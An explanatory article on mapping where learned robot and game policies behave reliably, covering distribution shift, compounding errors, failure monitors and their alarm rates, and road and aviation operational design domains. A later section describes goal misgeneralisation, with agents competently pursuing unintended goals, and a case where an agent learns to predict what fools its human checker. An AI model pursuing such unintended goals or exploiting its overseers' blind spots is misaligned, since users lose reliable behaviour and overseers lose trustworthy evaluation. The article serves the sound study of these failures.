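# Mapping where a learned policy can be trusted before deployment

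## Learned policies, rollouts and alarms

A learned policy is a trained model that maps observations to actions. Engineers use learned policies to move robot arms, steer vehicles and play games, mostly where writing the rules by hand would be too hard. A trained policy performs well in some situations and badly in others, and training doesn't record which. The policy's competence envelope is the set of situations where it behaves as intended with at least a stated probability. Developers want to find the limits of this envelope before release, and they want a running system to raise an alarm when it leaves the envelope. They declare in advance the conditions a system is meant for, build detectors for inputs unlike the training data, and look for mistakes by tracing decisions back to features of the input.

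### Observations, actions and rollouts

An observation is what the policy receives at one moment, such as a camera image, the angles of a robot's joints or a written instruction. An action is what the policy outputs, such as a target position for a gripper or a button press. Sensors produce an observation, the policy computes an action, and motors carry it out. The action changes what the sensors measure next, and the loop repeats. If o_t is the observation at step t, the policy π assigns a probability π(a | o_t) to each possible action a, and the system carries out an action drawn from those probabilities.

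A rollout is one run of this loop on a task, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. It is the natural unit for counting because the user cares about the outcome of the whole run, and a single clumsy movement may do no harm.

A robot arm that picks up objects and places them elsewhere is a standard test case. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper and one fixed depth camera. Its tasks include putting a red block on a blue plate. At each decision, the policy outputs the gripper's next position and rotation, and whether it should be open or closed. A motion planner moves the arm there, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy decides again. In the basic setting, without deliberate disturbances, the arm succeeded in 96.9% of 130 rollouts.

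A much simpler case is CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure how well policies cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A program generates each level at random. The policy controls a character, the agent, that starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. In a later version of the game, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the obstacles between them are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. The level ends when the agent dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward. Since the coin is always at the right-hand end, a policy that heads for coins earns the same reward as one that simply heads right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explored this ambiguity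 by moving the coin.

### How a policy learns

CoinRun policies learn through reinforcement learning. The policy plays the game, and a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters so that actions leading to more reward become more probable, without anyone showing the agent how to jump. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million time steps, which is easy to do in a simulated game.

It is not cheap on a real arm. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out, real attempts take time, equipment and human supervision, and a failure may damage an object or leave the robot stuck. Many robot developers therefore use imitation learning. A person demonstrates the task, for instance by guiding the arm through it, and the developer records pairs of observations and actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats these pairs as a prediction problem. Training minimises

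L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | o)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and the average E runs over the recorded pairs. The loss falls as the policy gives higher probability to whatever the demonstrator did. A low loss does not guarantee a working robot, though. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that some demonstrators grasp by the handle and others by the rim. A policy that outputs the average of the two may close its gripper on neither.

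To build a vision-language-action (VLA) model, developers take a model that has already learned from large collections of images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations until it can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The resulting model can respond to objects and phrases that never appeared in the robot data. However, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch in which perception and language generalise broadly while behaviour depends on comparatively scarce robot data. For example, a VLA model may correctly identify a new cup but fail to lift it.

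### The training distribution and departures from it

The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from and how often each occurs. For CoinRun it is easy to state, because a program generates the levels. For the arm it is whatever the demonstrators happened to set up, including the objects, the table and the lighting.

A policy can fail even on new situations from its training distribution if training covered too few of them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained at 16,000. The best agent trained on roughly two million different levels instead of a fixed set.

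Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a model is used and those in its training data. Some kinds do more damage than others. Sometimes only the appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y | x) between an input and its correct label stays the same. For the arm, a new lamp changes how the red block looks but not the correct movement.

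At other times the content changes, such as when the table holds a kind of object that was absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats this semantic shift, the arrival of new categories, as separate from covariate shift, so an input can show either or both. For robots, unlike image classifiers, the correct movement may change too. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) separates visual changes, which alter what the robot first observes, from behavioural changes, which alter the best action. For example, a taller cup in the same colour looks much like the original, but the old grasp may miss it.

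A change in appearance alone can lower a policy's success rate. Li and colleagues ran two pick-and-place tasks on a second arm, with 40 rollouts per condition. Their earlier policy succeeded in 95% of rollouts in the basic setting, 72.5% with a changed background and 67.5% under changed lighting. A newer version with a memory of past observations succeeded in 100%, 100% and 75%. The samples are small, but the newer version's drop from 40 successes to 30 under changed lighting is unlikely to be due to chance.

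In tests of the earlier policy on the first arm, the gripper sometimes skipped an unfamiliar object and went straight to the destination, as if it had already picked the object up. The model still marked objects accurately in images from its original training set. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between those images, mostly ordinary photographs, and the computed top, front and side views that the policy uses on the robot.

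How much a given change lowers success also depends on the policy. Morgan and colleagues compared a VLA model called π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy that learned only from the benchmark's own demonstrations. On simulated single-arm tasks, visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by 28.6% on average and π0.5's by 7.7%. Rewording the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate by 19.2% but barely changed ACT's, most likely because the instruction had little effect on ACT's output to begin with. Random changes to the objects' starting positions remained a main difficulty for both. Larger models still have these problems. *RoboPRO* (2026), reviewing studies of current robot policies, lists lighting, textures, camera position and clutter as changes that still lower success, at different rates.

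### Why errors compound

A policy's mistakes can compound, unlike an image classifier's, because each action helps determine the next observation. If the gripper lands a centimetre to the left of where a demonstrator would have put it, the next image shows it in a position that may not appear in any demonstration. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the gripper may drift further. The policy has caused a distribution shift itself, without any change in the lighting or the objects.

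Errors can do much more damage when the arm cannot recover from them. Suppose a task has T steps and the policy errs with probability ε at each. If every error spoiled only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be εT. If the arm could never recover, an error at step t would also spoil the remaining steps, about T − t of them, and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2 when errors are rare. With one error per thousand steps, a 100-step task has on average 0.1 bad steps if the arm recovers immediately and about 5 if it never does. Doubling the task length raises these figures to 0.2 and about 19.

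That quadratic growth is the worst case for behaviour cloning, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) stresses that many tasks are easier, including the benchmarks then in common use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as forces or positions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. But *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points to work that identifies settings where guarantees need not worsen with length.

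The usual remedy is to train the policy on states that its own mistakes lead to. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the developer runs the policy, asks an expert for the correct action in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training data, trains again and repeats. Reinforcement learning already does something similar, since an agent that learns by playing CoinRun experiences the consequences of its own bad jumps.

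In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the trouble in practice comes from compounding errors, using a simulated arm that screws a leg into a table top. Their policies predicted several actions at once, and the researchers varied how many the arm carried out before taking a new observation. Errors have fewer chances to compound when the policy makes new decisions less often, so doing better with more actions between observations is a sign of compounding. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that reacted only to the current situation, the policy did best with four actions at a time. The advantage of carrying out several actions mostly faded between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations.

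The policy's limited memory turned out to matter more. Human demonstrators rely on memory as they pause, hesitate and line things up several times. A policy that receives only the last two images cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, and the simulated arm often hovered over the table leg, repeating a good approach until time ran out. DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions but not the hovering. This failure is hard to catch by looking for unusual inputs, because any one of those images could have come from a successful demonstration.

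### Counting alarms

A monitor can run beside the policy, output a score at every step that is higher when failure looks more likely, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) evaluates the monitor by rollout. A failed rollout with an alarm at any step is a true positive, and a successful rollout with no alarm is a true negative. An alarm during a successful rollout is a false alarm.

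Here is an invented set of 100 rollouts of a pick-and-place arm, sorted by the highest score the monitor gave during each.

| Highest score | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 12 | 4 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.7 | 6 | 16 |
| Below 0.4 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the true positive rate (the share of failures that set off an alarm) is 12 of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate (the share of successes that set off an alarm) is 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) is 12 of 16, or 75%. At a threshold of 0.4, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 failures, but it also interrupts 20 of the 80 successes, and precision drops to 18 of 38, or 47%.

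AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The failed rollout is in a higher band in 1,272 of them, and both rollouts are in the same band in 264. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,404/1,600, or about 0.88.

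A monitor with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be worth using. If the threshold stays at 0.7, the monitor still flags 60% of failures and 5% of successes when the arm improves enough to fail only once in a hundred rollouts. In 10,000 rollouts, it then catches 60 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine is correct. Precision falls because failures are rarer, even though the monitor is exactly as good as before at telling failures from successes.

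Researchers apply the same measures to detectors of unfamiliar inputs, where the positive cases are unfamiliar inputs rather than failures. A score of 0.88 for detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore not equivalent to 0.88 for detecting failures. The arm hovering over its table leg is a failure with nothing unfamiliar in view, and many rollouts under a new lamp succeed. The four numbers also don't reflect timing. An alarm on the last step of a failed rollout still counts as a true positive, even if the cup is already on the floor, so Agia reports the time of the first alarm separately.

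## What a competence envelope is

A developer who wants an alarm at the edge of the competence envelope first has to define the edge. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, provide most of a definition. Their robots combine a general-purpose AI model, which plans the task, with a learned policy, which does the grasping. The planner moves the gripper near an object and hands control to the policy, which is reliable only from some starting points. They call the set of these starting points the handoff boundary, although it is a region rather than a line:

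B_ε(π, u) = {o : P(o, u) ≥ 1 − ε}.

P(o, u) is the probability that policy π completes command u when starting from observation o, and ε is the highest failure probability the user will accept. Suppose the command is "put the red block on the blue plate" and ε is 0.05. A camera image of the table belongs to the set if the policy, started repeatedly from that image, would complete the command at least 95% of the time.

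The competence envelope is this set with "behaves as intended" in place of "completes the command." The change makes no difference if the policy is doing the right task, but it matters a great deal if the policy has learned to do a different task well. Each envelope applies to one policy and one command. An arm may lift blocks reliably but fail at stacking them, and retraining its policy produces a new envelope.

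### A term borrowed from aviation

"Competence envelope" is not a standard term. It appears in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations and technical systems cope with surprises. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has an envelope of performance, with a boundary that may be sharp or blurred and may move, and that the people responsible are easily overconfident about where it lies. Thoughtworks' *Competence envelope as a model for understanding system failures* (2025) applies the idea to software and the people who run it. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use the term for the conditions in which a model's predictions and the explanations of them are both reliable. The "skill envelope" in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) is a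 map of the space that a robot arm sweeps through during successful runs. It helps a planner avoid collisions but doesn't include a success rate.

The older idea behind most of these uses is an aircraft's flight envelope. At its simplest, this is a chart of the speeds and altitudes, or speeds and loads, at which an aircraft can fly. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the set of states within the limits of the structure, the aerodynamics, the engines and the controls. Engineers establish it mainly through flight tests. Combinations of conditions matter as much as single limits, since a speed that is harmless in level flight may overload the wings in a hard turn. US airworthiness rules, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), therefore require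 applicants to determine structural loads at all critical combinations of parameters, on and within the boundaries of the design envelope. Similarly, a robot arm may cope with either dim light or a taller cup, but not with both at once.

*Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) notes that staying within the traditional flight envelope, a chart of permitted conditions, may not prevent a loss of control. It distinguishes that envelope from a "dynamic envelope", the region where the aircraft is sure to remain controllable. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) addresses this concern in its definition of the envelope, which includes a state only if the aircraft can reach it from steady flight and return to steady flight, each within a set time.

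The analogy with aircraft is weakest when engineers have to predict performance between tested conditions. Aircraft engineers have equations of motion and a short list of variables, so they can infer a lot about the conditions in between from a few test flights. A policy that works from images has no comparable equations. Success under a bright lamp and under a dim one is some evidence that the policy will succeed under a medium one, but not a guarantee.

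### What each choice changes

A smaller ε gives a smaller envelope. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the policy succeeded in at least 82.2% of trials at every distance up to 40 mm from its training trajectories, and in 59.1% beyond 60 mm. With ε = 0.2, the envelope includes all distances up to 40 mm. With ε = 0.1, it excludes at least one of them, and with ε = 0.45 even the region beyond 60 mm is included. The right value depends on the use. If a packing job needs ten successful placements in a row and each succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the job succeeds only about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if the probability is 0.99.

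The developer also has to decide what counts as completion. The experiments in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) were meant to require a robot to hold the goal state for 300 steps, but the test program stopped each call at the first step that met the goal. Under this first-step rule, a block that touches the plate and then topples off counts as a success. The resulting envelope is therefore at least as large as the one under the holding rule.

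Fang and colleagues' definition covers the moment when the policy takes over. It can tell a planner whether to begin, but a good start may still lead somewhere bad. In one task in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, a grasp pushed a drawer closed, and none of the available policies could open it again from the position in which that left the arm. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, define a quantity for every state along the way. Their recoverability is

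ρ_π(s, k) = Pr[π succeeds within k more steps, starting from state s].

A rollout crosses the failure boundary at the first step where recoverability falls below a chosen threshold. The main analysis used a threshold of 50%, and repeat analyses used 35% and 20%. Recoverability depends partly on the time left, so a block beside the plate may be easy to recover with 200 steps left but impossible with ten.

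The two versions are consistent. Suppose the arm has a 95% chance of success at the start. After the grasp, about 96 rollouts in 100 might have the block held firmly, with a 99% chance of success. In the other four, the block has fallen off the table and the chance is zero. The average is still 95%. The starting state was inside the envelope, but those four rollouts have since left it, and a monitor should stop them.

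Averaging over situations can hide failures. If an arm always succeeds from 95 of 100 starting positions on a table and never from the other five, its average success rate is 95%, so a developer who treats the table as one situation will put all of it inside the envelope at ε = 0.05. But the arm will fail every time for a customer whose conveyor belt always delivers the block to one of those five positions. Treating each position as a separate situation would leave the five outside the envelope.

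A worst-case definition is stricter still. Mballo and colleagues compute the states from which an aircraft that has lost engine power can still land. A state counts only if the pilot can land however the wind varies within a fixed range. They also allow the aircraft to spend some time outside its normal limits, with a penalty, and prove that raising this penalty never enlarges the envelope. A worst-case envelope depends heavily on the range of disturbances. If the range for a robot arm includes a person snatching the block away, no situation qualifies.

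Finally, the developer has to choose the envelope's coordinates. Physical parameters such as the block's position, its friction and the brightness of the room are few, and a tester can set them. Chen and colleagues tested a block-placing arm under even lighting of 980 lux, then with a different tablecloth and background, randomised positions and 560 lux from one side. Anyone could roughly reproduce those conditions from the description. But the arm received camera images. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, and no one can describe a region of that space in a manual.

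Each choice of coordinates suits a different job. Chen and colleagues located the boundary in physical terms during training, because their simulator recorded the true position of every object. On the real robot, the policy had only a colour camera and joint measurements. A monitor there would have to estimate from these whether the arm had crossed a boundary that the developers had drawn using true positions.

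### Four regions that people confuse

The competence envelope depends on what the policy actually does, which distinguishes it from three related sets of conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer declares that a system is designed to operate. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions that the system may meet where it is deployed. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines both for automated driving and notes that the target domain may include conditions outside the ODD. The third set contains the situations that resemble the training data, and it depends on the data and on how similarity is measured.

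Suppose a developer trains a robot arm on plain wooden blocks on a white table and declares it suitable for single rigid objects under 500 g, indoors. A shop then buys it to sort returned goods. The conditions the arm was trained in, the conditions it was declared suitable for, and the conditions it is used in can all differ.

| Situation | Inside the ODD | Occurs at the shop | Resembles the training data | Arm behaves as intended |
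|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glossy mug slips out of the gripper | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A 2 kg paint tin is too heavy to lift | No | Yes | No | No |
| A soft cloth bag, which the arm lifts without trouble | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wooden block in a familiar place, above which the arm hovers until time runs out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wooden block on a green tablecloth, which the arm places correctly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
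| A wooden block on the developer's white table | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The glossy mug is the most worrying case because the developer has permitted something the arm cannot do. The paint tin is the shop's problem unless the arm can recognise it and refuse. The declaration is too cautious about the cloth bag, which makes the arm less useful to the shop but is otherwise harmless. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the hovering arm and might raise a false alarm over the green tablecloth. The last row shows that a high success rate in the laboratory may concern situations the customer never has.

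In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) measured some of these mismatches with a simulated race car. They trained a driving policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on three harder tracks, which had sharp corners and right turns. They also added a safety filter, a program that overrides the policy's actions when they would lead to a crash. They use "ODD" for the conditions in which the filter's assumptions hold, including its assumption about tyre grip. Inside the ODD, the policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it. They then lowered the grip without updating the filter, which took the car outside the ODD. Without the filter, the policy crashed in all 60 laps. With the filter on a cautious setting it completed all 60, and on a permissive setting it crashed in ten.

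The policy was therefore unreliable inside the ODD, and the filtered car could be reliable outside it. The policy alone and the car with its filter also have different envelopes. The user cares about the envelope of the whole system, but the developer needs to know both, because the system depends more heavily on a filter that constantly corrects a poor policy than on one that rarely intervenes.

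### Luck and hidden differences

A badly aimed gripper may catch the edge of a block, flick it into the air and land it on the plate. One such success doesn't put the situation inside the envelope, because the definition depends on the probability of success. If the flick works three times in ten, the situation is outside any reasonable envelope.

A policy can also succeed consistently because something in its environment makes up for its mistake. Suppose it always releases the block too early, but the plate's raised rim always stops the block from sliding off. The situation is correctly placed inside the envelope because the policy succeeds every time with this plate, but it can't be expected to succeed with a flat one.

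Shakhovska and colleagues prove a related limit for models that classify inputs. They take two models that are identical except that one gives weight to a feature whose value is always zero in the test data. Both models give the same outputs in testing, so they have the same accuracy, confidence and score on every other measure that uses only inputs, outputs and correct answers. Once the feature becomes active in use, their predictions diverge. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference beforehand requires looking at how the model computes its answer. A tester who already suspects the feature can instead collect test data in which it is active, which for the arm means buying a flat plate.

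Hidden physical differences cause more trouble for the definition. Imagine two blocks that look identical on camera, one dry and one coated in a thin film of oil. The arm places the dry block 98% of the time and the oily one 20% of the time. If 90% of blocks are dry, the probability of success given the image is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.902,

so the image is just inside the envelope at ε = 0.1. If the share of oily blocks doubles to 20%, the figure falls to 0.824 and the same image is outside. The policy, the image and the blocks have not changed, only how often each kind of block turns up. An envelope of observations therefore depends on the place of deployment in a way that is easy to overlook.

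Defining the envelope by physical state avoids this, because dry blocks fall inside it and oily blocks outside. But no monitor can distinguish them using the first image. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit with depth. After they improved their policy, the remaining failures occurred at positions where the single camera could not resolve the object's distance.

Using the whole history of observations instead of a single one helps a little. When the gripper closes and the block starts to slip, the next few images differ, but the block may already be falling. In Borquez and Fisac's experiment, the confidence monitor used laser scans of the track and could not detect tyre grip. It still made the filter more cautious in the right places, because the sharp corners that looked unfamiliar were also the ones where low grip was dangerous. On a familiar bend with an oil patch, the same monitor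 would probably have stayed confident.

### Capable behaviour with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines it by three criteria: the model has the capabilities the intended task needs, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour does fit some other task. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal or want anything. Provisionally, a model counts as capable of a task if a little more training or a different prompt would make it do the task well.

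One of its examples shows how this differs from ordinary failure. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner bot that always took the right route. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that took a wrong route, it skilfully followed the partner past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations included the penalties. It scored well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

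*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that CoinRun agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end still ran there after experimenters moved it. *ReSteer* (2026) similarly reports many states in which a robot could have done either of two tasks, but changing the instruction did not reliably change what it did. Such a robot arm might finish placing the red block neatly after someone has asked for the green one.

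High average reward in training gives little protection against failure in deployment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly require the same moves. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward. A training method that stops within 1% of the best possible score may therefore produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Suppose that 90% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese elsewhere, and that going to the corner loses at least 80% of the maximum reward in each of them. The mouse then loses at least 72% of the maximum reward on average.

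They prove that a worst-case objective avoids this. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets in a maze and the reward the best policy would get there. If training reduces the largest regret over all mazes to nearly its minimum, the policy will perform close to the best possible on any mixture of those mazes. The proof assumes that the trainer can produce mazes with the cheese elsewhere and can reward the mouse correctly in them. Current methods only approximate the objective. In experiments, they misgeneralised less often than standard training but still did so in some cases.

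These cases are why task success and intended behaviour need separate measures. For example, two arms might each be told 100 times to put the red block on the plate while a green block lies nearby. One reaches for the red block every time but drops it in 40 rollouts. The other places a block perfectly every time, but in 40 rollouts it is the green one. Both have a success rate of 60%. The first arm needs a better grip, and the second needs training with the red block in varied positions. A monitor that detects hesitation or clumsy movement might catch the first arm's failures but would probably miss the second's.

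A perfect success rate can also leave the arm's goal unknown. Suppose the user wants the red block, and it is always on the left. An arm that takes whatever is on the left succeeds every time, and each of those situations is inside the envelope because the arm does what the user wanted. A tester can distinguish this arm from one that goes for the red block only by putting the red block on the right. A developer should therefore report both how often the arm completes the task and which object it goes for in tests where the likely goals conflict.

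*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives an example of this kind of measurement. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs per pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Reaching neither suggests a lack of capability, while a steady preference for one object is evidence about the agent's goal. The preferences were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and preferences from an early stage of training often persisted through a later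 stage with a different target.

Such tests are easy to set up with coloured blocks, because anyone can see which block the arm picked up. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent is trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. The two goals differ only on code that fools the engineer, and a tester who relies on the same engineer's judgement cannot tell which one the agent has learned.

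## The operational design domain

Developers rarely know a policy's whole competence envelope, but customers and regulators still have to decide where the system may operate. To help them, the developer declares an operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition comes from SAE J3016, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) first issued in 2014 to define levels of driving automation. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) quotes this definition, under which the ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Examples include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The ODD is limited for vehicles at SAE levels 1 to 4 and would be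 unlimited at level 5.

"Designed to function" describes the developer's intention, not the vehicle's performance. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) is less consistent, because its scope refers to the conditions a system is designed for, while its introduction refers to conditions in which the system can drive safely. The introduction's wording is close to describing a competence envelope. To move from the first meaning to the second, a developer needs evidence that the declared conditions lie inside that envelope.

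### The ISO 34503 hierarchy

ISO 34503 gives developers a hierarchy of attributes for describing road conditions, mainly for vehicles at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a driver must take over when the system signals, and at level 4 the system handles all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD).

| Top-level attribute | What it covers | Main subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location | Zones, drivable area, junctions, permanent and temporary structures |
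| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and data links | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates, illumination, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the vehicle itself |

A traffic light counts as scenery because it stays in one place, even though its colour changes. Each subdivision has its own subdivisions. Those of the drivable area, for example, are type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

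Developers can choose how much detail to give, but naming an attribute includes everything below it in the hierarchy. A developer who writes "rainfall" declares the vehicle fit for all rain, including cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer must use a lower level of the hierarchy and write "rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour". Naming a zone also includes everything inside it that the developer does not explicitly exclude. Developers may add attributes that the hierarchy lacks, provided they justify them and give an objective way to measure them.

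The standard also requires an ODD to be readable by people and to have objective boundaries. Statements in it can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. For example, ISO describes a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also involve time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. The manufacturer decides where the boundaries lie.

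ISO 34503 grew out of a British taxonomy, PAS 1883:2020. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the international standard, with more examples and a fuller account of the grammar of ODD statements. The guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. According to BSI, it has detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time. Such variation can be large. If 2.4 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and none falls in the rest of the hour, the hourly average is below the 2.5 mm limit, but the rate during those ten minutes is 14.4 mm per hour.

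### A shuttle's ODD and two test scenarios

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital site. Any condition missing from the table is outside the ODD.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Zone | A 3 km loop on the hospital site, except during roadworks |
| Junctions | The four T-junctions on the loop |
| Road surface | Asphalt, dry or wet, without snow, ice or standing water |
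| Illumination | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux |
| Rainfall | Below 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over any five minutes |
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, and cars at up to 30 km/h |
| Shuttle speed | Up to 25 km/h in dry weather and 15 km/h in rain |

A test scenario adds events to the conditions listed in an ODD. To turn the rainfall attribute into a scenario, a tester might choose a pedestrian crossing, daylight, rain at 2.0 mm per hour and a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h. A pedestrian steps out when the shuttle is 10 metres away, and the shuttle should stop before the crossing. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 6.4 metres to stop. At 25 km/h it would need about 15.5 metres, so the lower speed limit matters if rain makes pedestrians harder to detect at a distance.

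ISO recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. The tester can repeat the run at 2.4 mm per hour, then increase the rain to 4 mm per hour mid-trip. The shuttle should then end the trip safely. In a last run, it is already raining at 4 mm per hour when a passenger boards, and the shuttle should not set off.

For the attribute "other road users", the tester might have a cyclist overtake on a dry road as the shuttle pulls away from a stop at 10 km/h. In the plan, the cyclist rides at 15 to 25 km/h and cuts in 2 to 6 metres ahead. Each run uses one value from each range, such as 20 km/h and 3 metres. The shuttle should restore a safe gap without braking so hard that standing passengers fall. For a test outside the ODD, the tester could put a horse and rider on the loop. ISO counts horse riders as vulnerable road users, but the shuttle's table does not include them.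 The shuttle should stay at its stop. To do so, it or someone supervising it must be able to tell a horse from a bicycle.

ISO 34503 doesn't specify how many cyclists are enough, because its scope excludes basic test procedures for ODD attributes and requirements for monitoring them. BSI's guide has the same two exclusions. Under ISO 34503, the vehicle or its dispatcher should compare current conditions with the ODD and respond before an exit, but the standard doesn't specify how accurate that comparison must be. Two developers could set the same 2.5 mm rainfall limit, and one might measure rain with a calibrated gauge while the other estimates it from a camera.

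### Aviation and rail

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for a more detailed version that applies to the part containing the trained model. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to certain airports, and the ODD might add ranges for the camera's angle, distance and contrast. Developers use the ODD to select training data and later to monitor the data that arrives in service, so an aviation ODD is more closely tied to the training distribution than a road vehicle's ODD.

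Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, similarly contrast the scenario-based ODDs of road vehicle developers with their own approach for aircraft, which starts from data. There is little official guidance on writing an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies the step from the system's operational domain to the model's ODD as a key remaining difficulty in using EASA's framework.

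EASA's 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for models that no longer change after approval. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, so a policy trained on demonstrations would meet the criterion on learning methods, but one trained by reinforcement learning, like the CoinRun agents, would not. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. EASA is also writing regulations, and published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

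The industry's own standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their presentation of a draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before use. It also excludes functions at aviation's two highest assurance levels, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation gave a target date of June 2026, but in late 2026 EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on how reinforcement learning would fit is due by June 2027.

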